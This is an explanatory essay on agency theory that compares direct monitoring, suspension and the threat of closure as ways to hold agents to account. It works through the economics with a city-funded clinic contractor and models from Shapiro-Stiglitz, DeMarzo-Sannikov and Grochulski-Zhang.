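# Holding autonomous agents to account: the threat of closure compared with direct monitoring

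## What do closure and direct monitoring each ask of a principal?

A principal-agent relationship exists when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and leaves the agent some freedom in how to do it. Shareholders are principals to managers, as voters are to politicians and patients are to doctors. Ross, who helped found the economic theory of agency in 1973, thought nearly every contract contained an element of it. Because the principal lives with the result while the agent bears the burden of the work, the agent may gain by doing less than the principal wants, or by doing it differently.

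A principal can deal with this in two broad ways. Under direct monitoring it observes what the agent does, continuously or by inspection, and so can judge or correct single actions. Under the threat of closure it leaves the agent alone and ends the mandate afterwards if results are bad: it dismisses the employee, lets the contract lapse, revokes the licence or shuts the system down. ("Closure" is the usual word for charter schools, which independent operators run on public money, but voters who throw out a government are doing much the same thing.)

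Both methods require the principal to have some power over the agent. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (2012) calls A accountable to B if both understand that A has a duty to act on B's behalf, and if B has the power to reward or sanction A for how A does so. By this definition, a principal that monitors an agent fully still doesn't hold it to account unless the principal can act on what it observes.

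### A clinic that the city cannot see into

Suppose a city pays a contractor to run a public clinic. The doctor can spend twenty minutes with a patient or six, and can check the patient's other drugs or skip the check. Nobody from the city is in the room to see. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. The second term comes from insurance, where an owner with full fire cover has less reason to be careful with matches.

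*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) also uses physician and patient as its leading example, and names the two conditions that make the principal's problem hard: the principal cannot observe the action directly, and the action affects the outcome but does not fully determine it. If good consultations always produced healthy patients, the city could judge the consultations by the patients' health. Arrow also separates hidden action from hidden information, where the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. A camera in the consulting room would show the city which drug the doctor prescribed, but the city would need a second doctor to tell whether it was the right one.

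*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), a survey that counts AI agents among the newer applications, gives a numerical example that fits the clinic well. The numbers can be read as millions of dollars a year. The contractor can work carefully at a cost of 2, work half-heartedly at a cost of 1, or do nothing for free. Careful work brings a good year, worth 7 to the city, with probability 5/6, and a middling year, worth 1, with probability 1/6. Half-hearted work makes good and middling years equally likely. If the contractor does nothing, the city gets nothing.

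A middling year is weaker evidence of half-hearted work than it looks. If half of all contractors were careful and half were half-hearted, a quarter of the middling years would come from careful ones (1/6 divided by the sum of 1/6 and 1/2). A city that closed clinics after one middling year would wrongly close the ones run by those careful contractors.

The cost of the hidden action to the city depends on how much the city can take from the contractor. Dütting and colleagues assume limited liability, which in their model means that the agent never pays the principal. The city's best contract then pays 3 after a good year and nothing otherwise. A careful contractor expects to be paid 2.5 and spends 2, for an expected profit of 0.5, and the city expects to keep 3.5.

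If the city could see the work, it would pay a flat 2 for careful work and keep 4, so perfect observation is worth up to half a million dollars a year to it. If it could impose fines instead, it would also keep 4 without any monitoring, by paying 2.5 after a good year and collecting 0.5 after a middling one. The contractor's expected pay would then equal its cost, and it would gain nothing by slacking. In this example, direct monitoring is worth paying for only because the cap on losses prevents the city from fining the contractor.

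That last step assumes a contractor who does not mind risk. Arrow points out that making the agent bear all the risk stops working once the risks are large compared with the agent's wealth, as they would be for most clinics. Capped losses can also tempt an agent to take gambles that are unlikely to succeed. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, compare an owner who runs a firm almost entirely on debt to someone playing poker with borrowed money and very little of his own.

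A contractor that cannot pay a fine can still lose its contract. Closure would take away the half million a year it earns above its costs. Whether that threat deters slack work depends on how often slack work is detected and how much the contractor values future earnings.

### What the principal sees, and what it does about it

The city has to decide whether to look at actions or results, and how to respond to what it finds. Comparisons of monitoring with closure tend to treat these as one decision. *Agency Theory*, a review by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), reports that behaviour-based contracts usually go with fixed salaries, process rules, close supervision and procedural audits, while outcome-based contracts usually go with piece rates, commissions and bonuses. But a principal can make the two decisions separately.

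| Response | The city has seen an action | The city has seen only results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the act | An inspector finds the drug cabinet unlocked and has the staff lock it | Not possible: the city does not know which act to correct |
| Fine | The city deducts a sum for each missing consent form | The city cuts the fee when too few patients improve |
| Suspend (stop work and pay for a time, then let the agent resume) | The clinic shuts for a month after an inspector sees unsterile instruments | The clinic shuts for a month after a run of infections |
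| Close | The city revokes the contract after catching staff inventing records | The city declines to renew after three poor years |

A principal needs to observe an individual act only if it wants to correct that act. A city can impose a fine, suspension or closure based on either kind of information, and direct monitoring may well end in closure.

A principal who relies on the threat of closure therefore needs information too, but a summary is enough. Arrow describes a rule that the economist Roy Radner analysed in 1981. The principal tracks only the running total of results and imposes a severe penalty if it falls too far below what a diligent agent would have produced by that date. With a suitable margin, the principal can make the chance of punishing a diligent agent very low and still, with probability one, eventually punish an agent who keeps shirking.

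Some invented figures show why adding up monthly results works. Suppose a careful clinic gets 80 patients' blood pressure under control in an average month and a slack one 75, and chance moves each monthly figure by about 10 either way. In a single month, the gap of 5 is too small to distinguish from chance. Over 36 months the gap grows to 180, while the chance variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of months, to about 60. The city can then tell the two clinics apart using one total for each, but only after three years of slack care.

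To apply the rule, however, the city needs more than the running total. It has to know what a diligent clinic would have achieved with the same patients, which is hard to estimate in a poor neighbourhood. Chance also has to affect each month independently, which it doesn't during a long epidemic. Having several clinics under the same conditions would help because, as Arrow notes, a principal can then estimate the luck they share by comparing agents with one another.

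Closure also has a limit that waiting longer does not remove. Dütting and colleagues set out a result by Hermalin and Katz that a principal cannot use payments tied to outcomes to induce an action if the agent can produce the same spread of outcomes at lower cost through another action or mixture of actions. The same reasoning applies to closure based on results, since it is also a consequence tied to outcomes. If the contractor can match a careful clinic's figures at lower cost by quietly turning away the sickest patients, the city cannot secure careful medicine by threatening closure over those figures. It would have to check who sought care and what happened to them.

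Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, derived the exact condition under which imperfect information improves on a contract based on the payoff alone. As Arrow explains it, an extra observation helps if it reveals something about the action that the outcome has not already revealed. An inspector who sits in on ten consultations probably adds information, even if ten is a small sample, while one who recounts the patients already in the monthly figures adds none. Arrow adds that when the observation is a noisy measure of the action itself, the best policy is to pay the agent very little whenever the measure falls low enough, whatever the outcome. Monitoring can therefore involve harsh thresholds, just as closure does.

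*Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) extends the standard model by letting the principal inspect the agent's actions at a cost, so the principal chooses both how much to inspect and how much to pay. Zhang and Papagiannidis give the conventional advice, which is to govern behaviour when actions are fairly easy to observe and outcomes are noisy or slow, and to govern outcomes when the principal can measure them at reasonable cost and the agent can bear the risk. The clinic fits neither case well, because consultations are hard to observe and health outcomes are both noisy and slow.

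### The costs of delegating

Under Jensen and Meckling's standard definition, agency costs are the sum of the principal's monitoring expenditures, the agent's bonding expenditures and a residual loss.

For the clinic, monitoring expenditures pay for the inspectors and the people who read patient files. But Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" broadly, to include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules. A cap on the clinic's drug budget is monitoring in their sense but not direct monitoring, since the city can impose it without observing anything the doctors do.

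Bonding expenditures are what the contractor spends to reassure the city. It might pay an outside accountant to audit its books, or post a sum that it forfeits if staff commit fraud. It might also accept limits on its own decisions, such as requiring a second signature for strong painkillers. Jensen and Meckling note that such limits do some harm even when everyone is honest, because they block some good decisions along with the bad ones. For example, a patient who needs painkillers on a busy night may have to wait an hour for a second doctor to arrive and sign.

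The residual loss is the monetary value of the harm that remains after sensible monitoring and bonding, in this case from rushed appointments that nobody caught. It arises because the agent doesn't bear the full loss its decisions cause. Jensen and Meckling give the example of an owner-manager who has sold 5 percent of the firm and so bears only 95 cents of each dollar he spends on office comforts. The problem is worse with a contractor on a flat fee, which keeps every dollar it saves by shortening appointments while the patients bear the harm.

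They also warn against treating any such cost as proof of waste. All delegation involves agency costs, so it is more useful to compare an arrangement with others the city could adopt. A city that replaces inspections with the threat of closure spends less on monitoring but will usually accept a larger residual loss while it waits for results. The trade is worthwhile if the savings exceed the added loss.

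Jensen and Meckling expect an agent's conduct to stray further from the principal's interest the more it costs to replace the agent, which bears on closure in particular. The gap stays small when the job needs little knowledge specific to the organisation, performance is easy to evaluate and finding a successor is cheap. A city with five qualified operators waiting to bid is well placed to threaten closure. The threat is much weaker, and the contractor knows it, when the city's only clinic holds all the patient records and the nearest alternative is forty miles away.

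### Deterring, selecting and stopping

Closure can improve care in three ways. It can deter poor care, because contractors who fear losing the clinic try harder, and if the fear is strong enough the city may never have to close anything. It can select among contractors, because the city replaces poor ones with new ones, some of whom are better. And it can stop harm, because a contractor that no longer runs a clinic no longer mistreats patients there.

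The three differ widely in another invented case. A city has ten clinics. Eight are careful and make 5 serious errors a year each, and two are careless and make 25 each, for a total of 90. If the threat of closure makes the careless clinics careful, errors fall to 50 and all ten stay open. If the threat changes nobody's behaviour, and the city closes the two and replaces them from a pool in which one contractor in five is careless, each newcomer makes 9 errors on average and the total falls to 58. If the city closes the two without replacing them, it records 40 errors, the lowest total, but leaves those clinics' patients without a doctor.

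Fearon's subtitle, "Selecting Good Types versus Sanctioning Poor Performance", contrasts two of these routes. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model how the two interact when voters observe incumbents' performance and decide whether to replace them. Some politicians always make an effort, and the rest are opportunists who may shirk. Good long-run outcomes are attainable under all conditions, but for different reasons. Where conditions favour incentives, effort can last, although the model also allows equilibria (stable patterns in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) where some shirking persists. Where conditions are unfavourable, replacement never fully disciplines the opportunists, and good outcomes come mainly from selecting politicians who always make an effort.

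A city could therefore end up with good clinics and be wrong about why, because the average error rate across clinics doesn't show whether contractors improved under the threat (deterrence) or better ones replaced them (selection). To tell, the city has to compare the same contractor before and after the threat became real, and compare newcomers with the contractors they replaced. The answer affects what the city should do next, because selection fails if the pool of newcomers is no better than the contractors it removes, and deterrence fails if contractors don't believe the threat or don't care about the future.

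Closing a clinic to stop harm requires less of the city than threatening closure to deter it. Closure works even on a contractor who never considered the threat, provided that the city can end the mandate and has somewhere to send the patients. But it takes effect only when the clinic shuts, and a city that judges by results alone may take years to close it. An inspector who sees a nurse about to reuse a needle can intervene immediately and leave the clinic open.

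## How can the threat of closure discipline an agent who is rarely observed?

A principal can leave an agent almost unobserved if the agent earns more from the mandate than it could earn anywhere else, because the fear of losing those extra earnings can keep the agent careful between inspections. But the principal has to pay for these extra earnings, and they must be larger the less often misconduct comes to light. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out this relation for employers and workers in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. A version for the city's clinic, with time divided into years, needs only a few lines of algebra.

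### What the contractor must stand to lose

Suppose the city pays the contractor w a year, after unavoidable running costs. Careful work costs the contractor a further e a year. If it lost the clinic, its staff and capital would earn u a year elsewhere. A dollar next year is worth δ dollars to it today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If the contractor does slack work in a given year, the city finds out with probability q and closes the contractor's mandate at the end of that year. Assume for now that the city never closes a careful contractor.

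A careful contractor earns w − e − u more each year than it would elsewhere. Economists call this surplus a rent. The contractor's stake S is the value today of keeping the rent for good, which is this year's rent, plus δ times next year's, plus δ² times the one after, and so on:

S = (w − e − u) / (1 − δ)

Now let the contractor consider one slack year. It saves e immediately. With probability q it loses S, but only from next year, so its expected loss is δqS. It will work carefully only if

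e ≤ δqS

This is the no-shirking condition. Checking a single slack year is enough, because every year looks the same to the contractor, and if one slack year does not pay then neither does a string of them. Substituting for S gives the smallest rent that works:

rent ≥ e(1 − δ) / (δq)

Suppose half-hearted work saves the contractor $1 million a year (e), as in the earlier example, and δ = 0.9. If slack work comes to light one year in ten (q = 0.1), the rent has to be at least about $1.1 million a year. If it comes to light every other year (q = 0.5), about $220,000 a year is enough.

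A contractor that saves 10 by slacking, with a one-in-ten chance of being punished for it, must stand to lose 100 to be deterred. A discount factor (δ) of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of 11.1 percent, so the required rent is 11.1, one year's interest on that 100. A more impatient contractor costs more to deter. With δ = 0.8, the interest rate is 25 percent and the rent rises to 25.

In the earlier example, the contractor made half a million dollars a year above its costs. A flat annual profit of that size would deter slack work only if q were at least 0.22.

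The city might prefer a pay cut to closure, since it is less disruptive. Shapiro and Stiglitz rule this out in their model because a worker on lower pay has less to lose, and would simply shirk again. (Suspension is a different case.)

### How much to inspect, and how much to pay

The city can raise q by inspecting more. Suppose each unit of q costs it c a year, so that certain detection would cost c and a one-in-ten chance a tenth of that. The city's bill for keeping the contractor careful is then

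e(1 − δ)/(δq) + cq

More inspection lowers the rent and raises the cost of inspectors. The bill is smallest where a little more inspection saves exactly as much rent as it costs, that is, where c = e(1 − δ)/(δq²). Solving for q gives

q = √( e(1 − δ) / (δc) )

With c = 20, q is about 0.24. Rent and inspection then cost the city about 4.7 each, or 9.4 in total. The city would pay 13.1 at q = 0.1, mostly in rent, and 12.2 at q = 0.5, mostly to inspectors.

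The two parts of the bill are always equal at the optimum. If inspection became four times as expensive, the city should halve q, and both parts would double. So a principal whose agent is expensive to watch should inspect less often and pay the agent more. Shapiro and Stiglitz draw the same conclusion for firms, and use it to explain why identical workers may earn different wages in different places.

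Even at q = 1, the city must pay the contractor a rent of 1.1 to deter slack work, because the contractor would save 10 this year and not lose the clinic until next year. The city would not need to pay this rent if it could correct slack work immediately.

This calculation gives money spent on rent and money spent on inspection the same weight, which is right for the city's budget. But rent moves money from the city to the contractor, while inspection uses people's time. In a competitive labour market with constant returns to scale, Shapiro and Stiglitz find that firms monitor too much, and that a tax on monitoring would leave people better off.

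### From severe fines to valuable jobs

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) starts from Gary Becker's 1968 argument that the cheapest way to achieve any given level of deterrence is to combine a minute chance of detection with an enormous punishment. If the city could fine the contractor any amount, it could cut q to 0.001 and threaten a fine of 10,000, or a billion dollars. A careful contractor would never pay the fine, so making it this large would cost the city nothing.

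With fines, the city can make up for rare inspection by raising the penalty at no expense, but it can't do this with closure. The most that closure can take from the contractor is S, and the city has to create S by paying rent year after year. At q = 0.001, the rent would be $111 million a year. This expense is why the cheapest mix above includes a fair amount of inspection.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, applied the economics of deterrence to law enforcers who might take bribes. They considered paying enforcers more while monitoring them, and requiring them to post bonds. They also proposed making enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation. When a job has a known end, the timing of the extra pay also matters, because an enforcer in the last year has no future extra pay to lose.

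Suppose the clinic contract runs for exactly two years, with q = 0.1. The city pays at the end of each year, but a contractor caught slacking gets only u for that year and loses the contract. In the second year, the contractor has no later year to lose, so only that year's pay can deter slacking, and it must be 100 above u. After the cost of careful work, the second year is worth 90 to the contractor, or 81 when discounted to the first year. A contractor that slacks in the first year therefore already risks losing 81, so the first year's pay needs to be only 19 above u. The city thus defers most of the reward. A pension that employees forfeit on dismissal has the same effect.

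*Incentive effects of terminations* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1983) applies the idea to credit as well as labour. A bank can seldom watch what borrowers do with a loan, but it can refuse to lend to them again.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's main addition was to work out what happens when every employer relies on dismissal. In their model the rent has to be at least

(e/q)(r + a + b)

where r is the interest rate, a is the rate at which dismissed workers find equally good jobs, and b is the rate at which jobs end for reasons unrelated to conduct. With a and b at zero, this is the clinic's formula again. But suppose a contractor that loses its clinic has an even chance each year of winning another just as good. The rent at q = 0.1 then jumps from 11.1 to 61.1.

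At full employment, a dismissed worker finds a new job immediately, so no wage is high enough to prevent shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that dismissal deters shirking only if some workers are unemployed despite being willing to work for the going wage or less. Their result depends on workers being identical, so that dismissal carries no stigma. Stigma would make closure harsher without increasing the rent. A city could try to create stigma by publishing the reasons for each closure, which would make other cities slower to hire the same contractor.

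### Closing a careful clinic by mistake

Careful clinics have poor years too, so a city that judges by results will sometimes close one. Suppose it closes a careful contractor with probability 0.05 in any year and a slack one with probability 0.15. Slacking still adds 0.10 to the risk of closure, so the contractor must still stand to lose 100. But it now expects to lose the clinic one year in twenty however well it behaves, and that makes each dollar of future rent worth less. Its stake is

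S = (w − e − u) / (1 − 0.95δ)

and the rent that satisfies the no-shirking condition is 16.1 instead of 11.1. False closure has exactly the effect of b in Shapiro and Stiglitz's formula. It adds 5 percent to an interest rate of 11.1 percent.

If the rent is large enough, no contractor slacks, so every clinic the city closes is a careful one. Levin (2000) reached a related result in the working paper *Relational Incentive Contracts*. Agreements in which the parties observe performance privately can end in separation even when everyone keeps to them.

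The city can reduce false closures by setting a more forgiving threshold. In an invented example, each year's results receive a score that averages 80 in a careful clinic and 70 in a slack one. Scores are normally distributed around these averages, with a standard deviation of 10. Replacing a contractor costs the city 50.

| The city closes below | Chance of closing a careful clinic | Chance of closing a slack clinic | Rent needed | Rent plus expected replacement cost |
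|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| 65 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| 75 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 11.0 | 26.4 |

The gap between a careful clinic's chance of closure and a slack one's is widest at a threshold of 75. But at that threshold even a careful contractor would expect to last little more than three years, so it would have little to lose from closure. At 50 the city almost never closes a careful clinic, but slack contractors are almost as safe, and only a huge rent would deter slacking. The rent needed is lowest at a threshold of about 66. Once the city counts the cost of replacing contractors, the best threshold drops to about 63, well below what a careful clinic normally achieves.

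*Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships* analyses how a buyer chooses the performance threshold below which it drops a supplier. A higher threshold makes the supplier work harder (the incentive effect) but ends more relationships that were worth keeping (the termination effect). The idea came from interviews at eight large companies in the Netherlands. One rated its suppliers green, yellow or red and told them it expected green, but only a red rating ended the contract. Another graded suppliers from A to D and asked for an A, but found only a D unacceptable.

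In the model, the buyer should be more forgiving when the relationship is worth a lot to it, and stricter when it has good alternatives. A city with five qualified operators waiting to bid should therefore set a higher score threshold for closing clinics than one with no other operator within forty miles. The threshold also depends on how much of the value a formal contract can secure. Opening hours are easier to write into a contract than a doctor's attention to a confused patient. If the total value stays the same but more of it comes from things like attention, the threshold should rise, because effort matters more and a clinic that delivers only what the contract can enforce is less worth keeping.

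A self-interested buyer sets the threshold higher than would be best for both parties together, because it ignores the supplier's losses and the cost of the supplier's extra effort. The model also assumes that the buyer will actually end the relationship when results fall below the threshold.

### Could the contractor buy its job?

The most persistent objection to this account is that the city should not have to give any rent away. A contract with a rent of 11.1 a year is worth 111, so contractors should be willing to pay an upfront fee of up to 111 to get it. The fee would not weaken the threat, because a contractor that has paid it still has the same future rent to lose. Or the city could ask for a bond of 100, pay the market rate of interest on it, and keep the bond if it discovered slack work. The contractor would then have 100 at risk while earning no more than it could elsewhere.

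Lorne Carmichael raised this objection against Shapiro and Stiglitz in 1985. In the simplest model by Dickens and colleagues, a firm that can demand a bond of any size pays only the going wage and spends nothing on monitoring.

Firms don't rely on rare checks and severe punishment. Dickens and colleagues counted from survey data that about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to keep track of 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Firms also reviewed every expense claim, when they could have checked a few and punished cheats severely. Explicit bonds were rare, so something must limit their use.

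The most obvious obstacle is probably the agent's limited wealth. The bond has to be e/q, so the agents who are hardest to observe need the largest bonds. Our contractor would have to raise $10 million to guarantee savings of $1 million a year. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that borrowing the money would not solve this, because a contractor that can go bankrupt may default on the loan.

But a lack of wealth explains why bonds are small better than it explains why there are none. Dickens and colleagues ask why firms do not at least take what cash new workers have, or start them on no pay. A partial bond would help the city too. If the city held a bond of 40, the contractor would need to have only another 60 at stake, and the rent would fall from 11.1 to 6.7.

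Shapiro and Stiglitz thought another problem was more fundamental. A principal that holds a bond gains by claiming that the agent shirked, and outsiders can't easily check the claim. Deferred pay has the same flaw, since the employer can dismiss people just before the large payments fall due. An entry fee would be no safer for the contractor, because the city could profit by closing clinics if it could sell the contract again each time. Paying the rent gradually avoids the problem, because the city has no accumulated sum to seize and would have to pay the next contractor the same rent.

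Giving the forfeited bond to a third party, such as the Red Cross in Dickens and colleagues' example, only partly protects the worker. The employer gains nothing by forfeiting the bond, but can still threaten to do so unless the worker accepts lower pay or worse conditions. Shapiro and Stiglitz accept that concern for their reputation should restrain employers. However, job applicants often cannot tell a fair dismissal from an unfair one. Dickens and colleagues doubt that fear of seizure is what usually limits bonds. If it were, large, well-known firms could take bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but they pay higher wages.

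The law treats bonds and dismissal differently. American and English courts refuse to enforce a contract term that takes more from the party who breaks the contract than the other side lost. A bond of 100 against a loss of perhaps 10 or 20 would probably fail that test. Courts have not usually regarded dismissal as a penalty, even when the employee loses far more than the employer did. Becker and Stigler saw that dismissal has a limit too, because employees with a lot to lose will spend heavily to fight it in court.

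Dickens and colleagues suspect that fairness matters most. Managers hesitate to impose punishments that look out of proportion, and a firm that asks honest workers for a bond shows that it doesn't trust them. Their evidence for this is mostly indirect, but the idea fits their comparison of landlords with video shops. A shop takes a deposit because it can't easily keep a careless customer from renting again somewhere else. A landlord can refuse to renew a lease and cares about the tenant's attitude, so landlords often charge slightly less than the market rent, which gives tenants a reason to want to stay.

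The objection is therefore partly right. Where agents are wealthy and trust the principal, or where a court can verify misconduct, bonds should replace much of the rent. Elsewhere the principal has to pay rent, monitor, or combine the two.

### When no court can enforce the agreement

A court can check whether the city paid and whether the contractor still runs the clinic, but it can't readily check whether the doctors took care. An agreement about care is therefore a relational contract, one that both sides keep only because they value the future relationship.

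In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) asked which agreements of this kind can last when both parties know how well the agent performed but cannot prove it to a court. An agreement holds only if the discounted joint gain from continuing rather than separating is at least the agent's cost of performing. Malcomson (2010), in a survey also called *Relational Incentive Contracts*, includes the case where the principal checks only some of the time. The joint gain must then be at least the agent's cost divided by the probability of a check.

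For the clinic with q = 0.1, the combined future gains to the city and the contractor must be worth at least 100 for an agreement to hold. If careful work creates a joint gain of 20 a year, the gains from next year onwards are worth 180 today, so an agreement is possible. If the joint gain is only 8 a year, the future gains are worth 72, and no way of dividing the money will make the agreement hold.

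The total matters, rather than the contractor's share alone, because the city can use its own share to motivate the contractor through a bonus. Suppose the contractor's share of the 180 is 20 and the city's is 160. The city promises a yearly bonus of 80 unless it finds slack work. A contractor caught slacking would lose 100, the bonus plus its future gain, which is just enough to deter slacking. The city will pay the 80 because it would lose 160 if it broke its promise. The contractor's rent is now only 2.2 a year.

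However, the fixed part of the contractor's pay has to fall to about 68 below u, or the bonus would be extra rent. For many contractors, that would mean paying the city at the start of each year for the right to run the clinic. MacLeod and Malcomson's result permits this because they deliberately leave out limits on wealth and liability. If the contractor cannot make such payments, the city again has to pay rent.

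The same analysis also weakens the case for bonds. When a court cannot tell who was at fault for a separation, a bond gives the contractor a reason to stay and the city an equal reason to end the contract and keep the money. The two effects cancel, so bonds make no additional agreements possible.

The relationship also cannot have a known last year. The contractor would slack in that year, and because both sides would foresee this, cooperation would fail in the year before, and so on back to the first. The two-year contract described earlier worked only because the contractor could rely on the city to make the large final payment.

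Levin (2003) found that the need for self-enforcement limits how much a principal can credibly promise. When the agent's actions are hidden, the best contract has only two levels of pay, so the city would gain nothing from a finely graded scale of bonuses. Both sides also need some idea of what the relationship is worth, and Halac (2012) examines what happens when they are unsure.

This creates a problem for cities that award contracts to the lowest bidder. Malcomson notes that future business motivates a supplier only if the supplier expects to profit from it, so competition must leave some profit. Rival bidders make a contractor easy to replace, but if they bid the price down to cost at every renewal, the contractor loses nothing by being replaced.

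An agreement that has held for years can also fail when the temptation to break it grows. Malcomson recounts how General Motors and Fisher Body agreed in 1919 to a ten-year exclusive deal for car bodies at variable cost plus 17.6 percent. The deal worked well until 1924, when General Motors wanted Fisher to move production of Buick bodies from Detroit to a site near the Buick assembly plant in Flint, and Fisher refused to fund the move. The economist Benjamin Klein argues that the prospect of future business could not secure so large an investment, though others dispute this. General Motors eventually took over Fisher.

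## When a record worsens, should the principal watch, suspend or close?

After an agent has a run of bad results, the principal can wait, start watching the agent, suspend it for a while or close it. Closing makes most sense when a replacement is easy to find. Otherwise, the principal often does better to suspend or watch, depending on what the agent could earn elsewhere and how much watching costs.

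These answers come from the theory of dynamic contracts. So far, the clinic contractor's stake has been the same every year, and the city has either closed the contract or left it alone. In a dynamic contract the stake is a running balance that rises with good results and falls with bad ones.

### A balance that moves with results

Suppose a contractor starts with a stake of 6 points, each worth $200,000. The stake rises by 1 point after a good month and falls by 2 after a bad one, and the city ends the contract when no points are left. A careful contractor has a one-in-three chance of a bad month. It would lose the contract within three months only if all three were bad, which has a probability of 1/27, or about 4 percent.

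The contractor has a reason to be careful because a bad month leaves it 3 points worse off than a good one. If slack work raises the chance of a bad month from one in three to one in two, the contractor loses an average of 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 points, or $100,000, in each slack month. Slack work saves it $1 million a year, or about $83,000 a month, so it loses more than it saves, even though no one can tell from a single month's result whether it slacked.

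If we ignore interest and any payments out of the balance, the city would close 66 percent of slack contractors within a year, but also 23 percent of careful ones. A careful contractor's stake doesn't grow on average, since two gains of 1 only make up for one loss of 2, so bad luck alone would eventually bring it to zero.

DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006), in *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous‐Time Agency Model*, derived a contract of this kind for a firm. A manager with little money of her own runs a project with unpredictable cash flows. Investors see only the cash she reports, and she keeps a fraction λ of every dollar she diverts. Her balance W is the value today of everything she can still expect under the contract, and it changes according to

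dW = γW dt − dI + β(dY − μ dt)

The first term is interest on what the investors owe her, at her own discount rate γ. The second, dI, is what they pay her now. The last multiplies the gap between the cash she reports (dY) and the cash they expected (μ dt) by a sensitivity β. She reports honestly only if β is at least λ. If she keeps 60 cents of each stolen dollar (λ = 0.6), each dollar she reports has to add at least 60 cents to her balance. Investors prefer to set β no higher than necessary, because a more volatile balance reaches closure sooner.

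An ordinary credit line can serve as the record. The firm draws on it to cover losses and repays it from profits. The manager owns part of the firm, but dividends begin only once the firm pays off the credit line. If the firm overdraws the line, it defaults and the project ends. The unused credit therefore shows how much more bad luck the manager can survive. DeMarzo and Sannikov show that the same contract works when the risk is that the manager secretly slacks rather than steals.

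*A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2008) studies an agent who dislikes both risk and effort. The principal sees only output and can commit to any contract based on it. The agent's balance, meaning its expected future payoff under the contract, rises and falls with output until it triggers retirement, quitting, replacement or promotion. A long run of success can also end the job, because an agent becomes more expensive to motivate as it gets richer.

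Results stop working as an incentive when the contractor's balance is almost gone. A contractor with a stake of 1 can lose only 1, so a bad month leaves it only 2 points worse off than a good one. A slack month costs it a third of a point, about $67,000, which is less than the $83,000 it saves. At this stage the city has to replace the contractor, remove the temptation or watch the work.

### Suspending the agent to rebuild its stake

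Suspension avoids the problem that Shapiro and Stiglitz saw in pay cuts, because a suspended contractor has no work on which to cut corners. During the suspension, the city doesn't need to give the contractor incentives and can rebuild its stake.

Grochulski and Zhang (2023), in *Termination as an incentive device*, worked out when suspension beats closure. They start from Sannikov's model, in which the firm can commit to a contract but cannot monitor the agent, and limited liability rules out fines. If the firm dismisses the agent, the firm gets R, the value of finding a replacement or liquidating the project, and the agent gets B, the value of its best alternative. A suspended agent neither works nor gets paid.

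When the agent's stake runs out, staying and leaving are both worth B to the agent. During a suspension the agent goes unpaid, but the firm still owes it what the contract promised, and that value grows at the rate of interest. The value of leaving remains B, so the agent's stake rises.

Suppose the interest rate is 1 percent a month and, for simplicity, the contractor's promised value is in dollars. A month's suspension gives the contractor a stake of $100,000 if its best alternative is worth $10 million. If the alternative is worth only $2 million, a month adds $20,000, so the city needs about five months to rebuild a $100,000 stake. If the alternative is worth nothing, the suspension would never end, because the stake would never grow.

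The city loses time while it waits. If ending the contract is worth $3 million to it, each month's delay costs 1 percent of that, or $30,000. Rebuilding a stake of $100,000 thus costs the city $30,000 with the first contractor and about $150,000 with the second. Per dollar of stake, the cost is R/B, which is 30 cents in the first case and $1.50 in the second. Grochulski and Zhang's test compares this cost with the benefit. The firm should suspend if

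F′(B) ≥ R/B

where F(W) is the firm's profit when it owes the agent W and plans to close at B. The slope F′(B) is how much the firm gains from the first dollar of stake.

If R is zero, the firm loses nothing by waiting, so suspension is better than closure whenever the relationship is profitable and the agent has a positive alternative. As R rises, the firm becomes more willing to close. It also sets steeper incentives because it wants to collect R sooner, so the agent works harder but doesn't last as long.

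A better alternative for the agent shortens the suspension, which favours suspending. But the firm also has to promise the agent more at all times to keep it, which reduces the profit the firm can expect after the suspension. When the value of the alternative, B, is low, the first effect is larger, because a small improvement shortens a very long suspension by a lot. When B is high, the suspension is already short and the loss of profit matters more. Suspension is therefore most valuable when B is moderate. Oddly, this means a firm may dismiss an agent with poor prospects and keep an otherwise identical agent with better ones.

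Grochulski and Zhang predict dismissals in low-level jobs, where replacing people is cheap, and in top jobs, where people have excellent alternatives, with suspensions in the skilled jobs in between. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, but it will be hard to test cleanly because near the boundary between dismissal and suspension, a small change in the employer's or the worker's alternatives can produce a large change in how long jobs last.

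The prediction is easier to apply to the city. It should close if five operators are waiting to bid, and suspend if the nearest other operator is forty miles away and the contractor could do moderately well elsewhere. But patients would have no doctor during a suspension, which may harm them, whereas the model assumes that the firm merely earns nothing while the agent is idle.

A city could reduce that harm by keeping the contractor on tasks that are easy to check. Grochulski and Zhang note that suspension works with any task that gives the agent no room to cheat, as long as the firm underpays for it. They give the example of a professor who gets a heavy teaching load after a period of little research. The contractor could spend two months giving vaccinations, which the city can count. An unpleasant task is better because it shortens the suspension.

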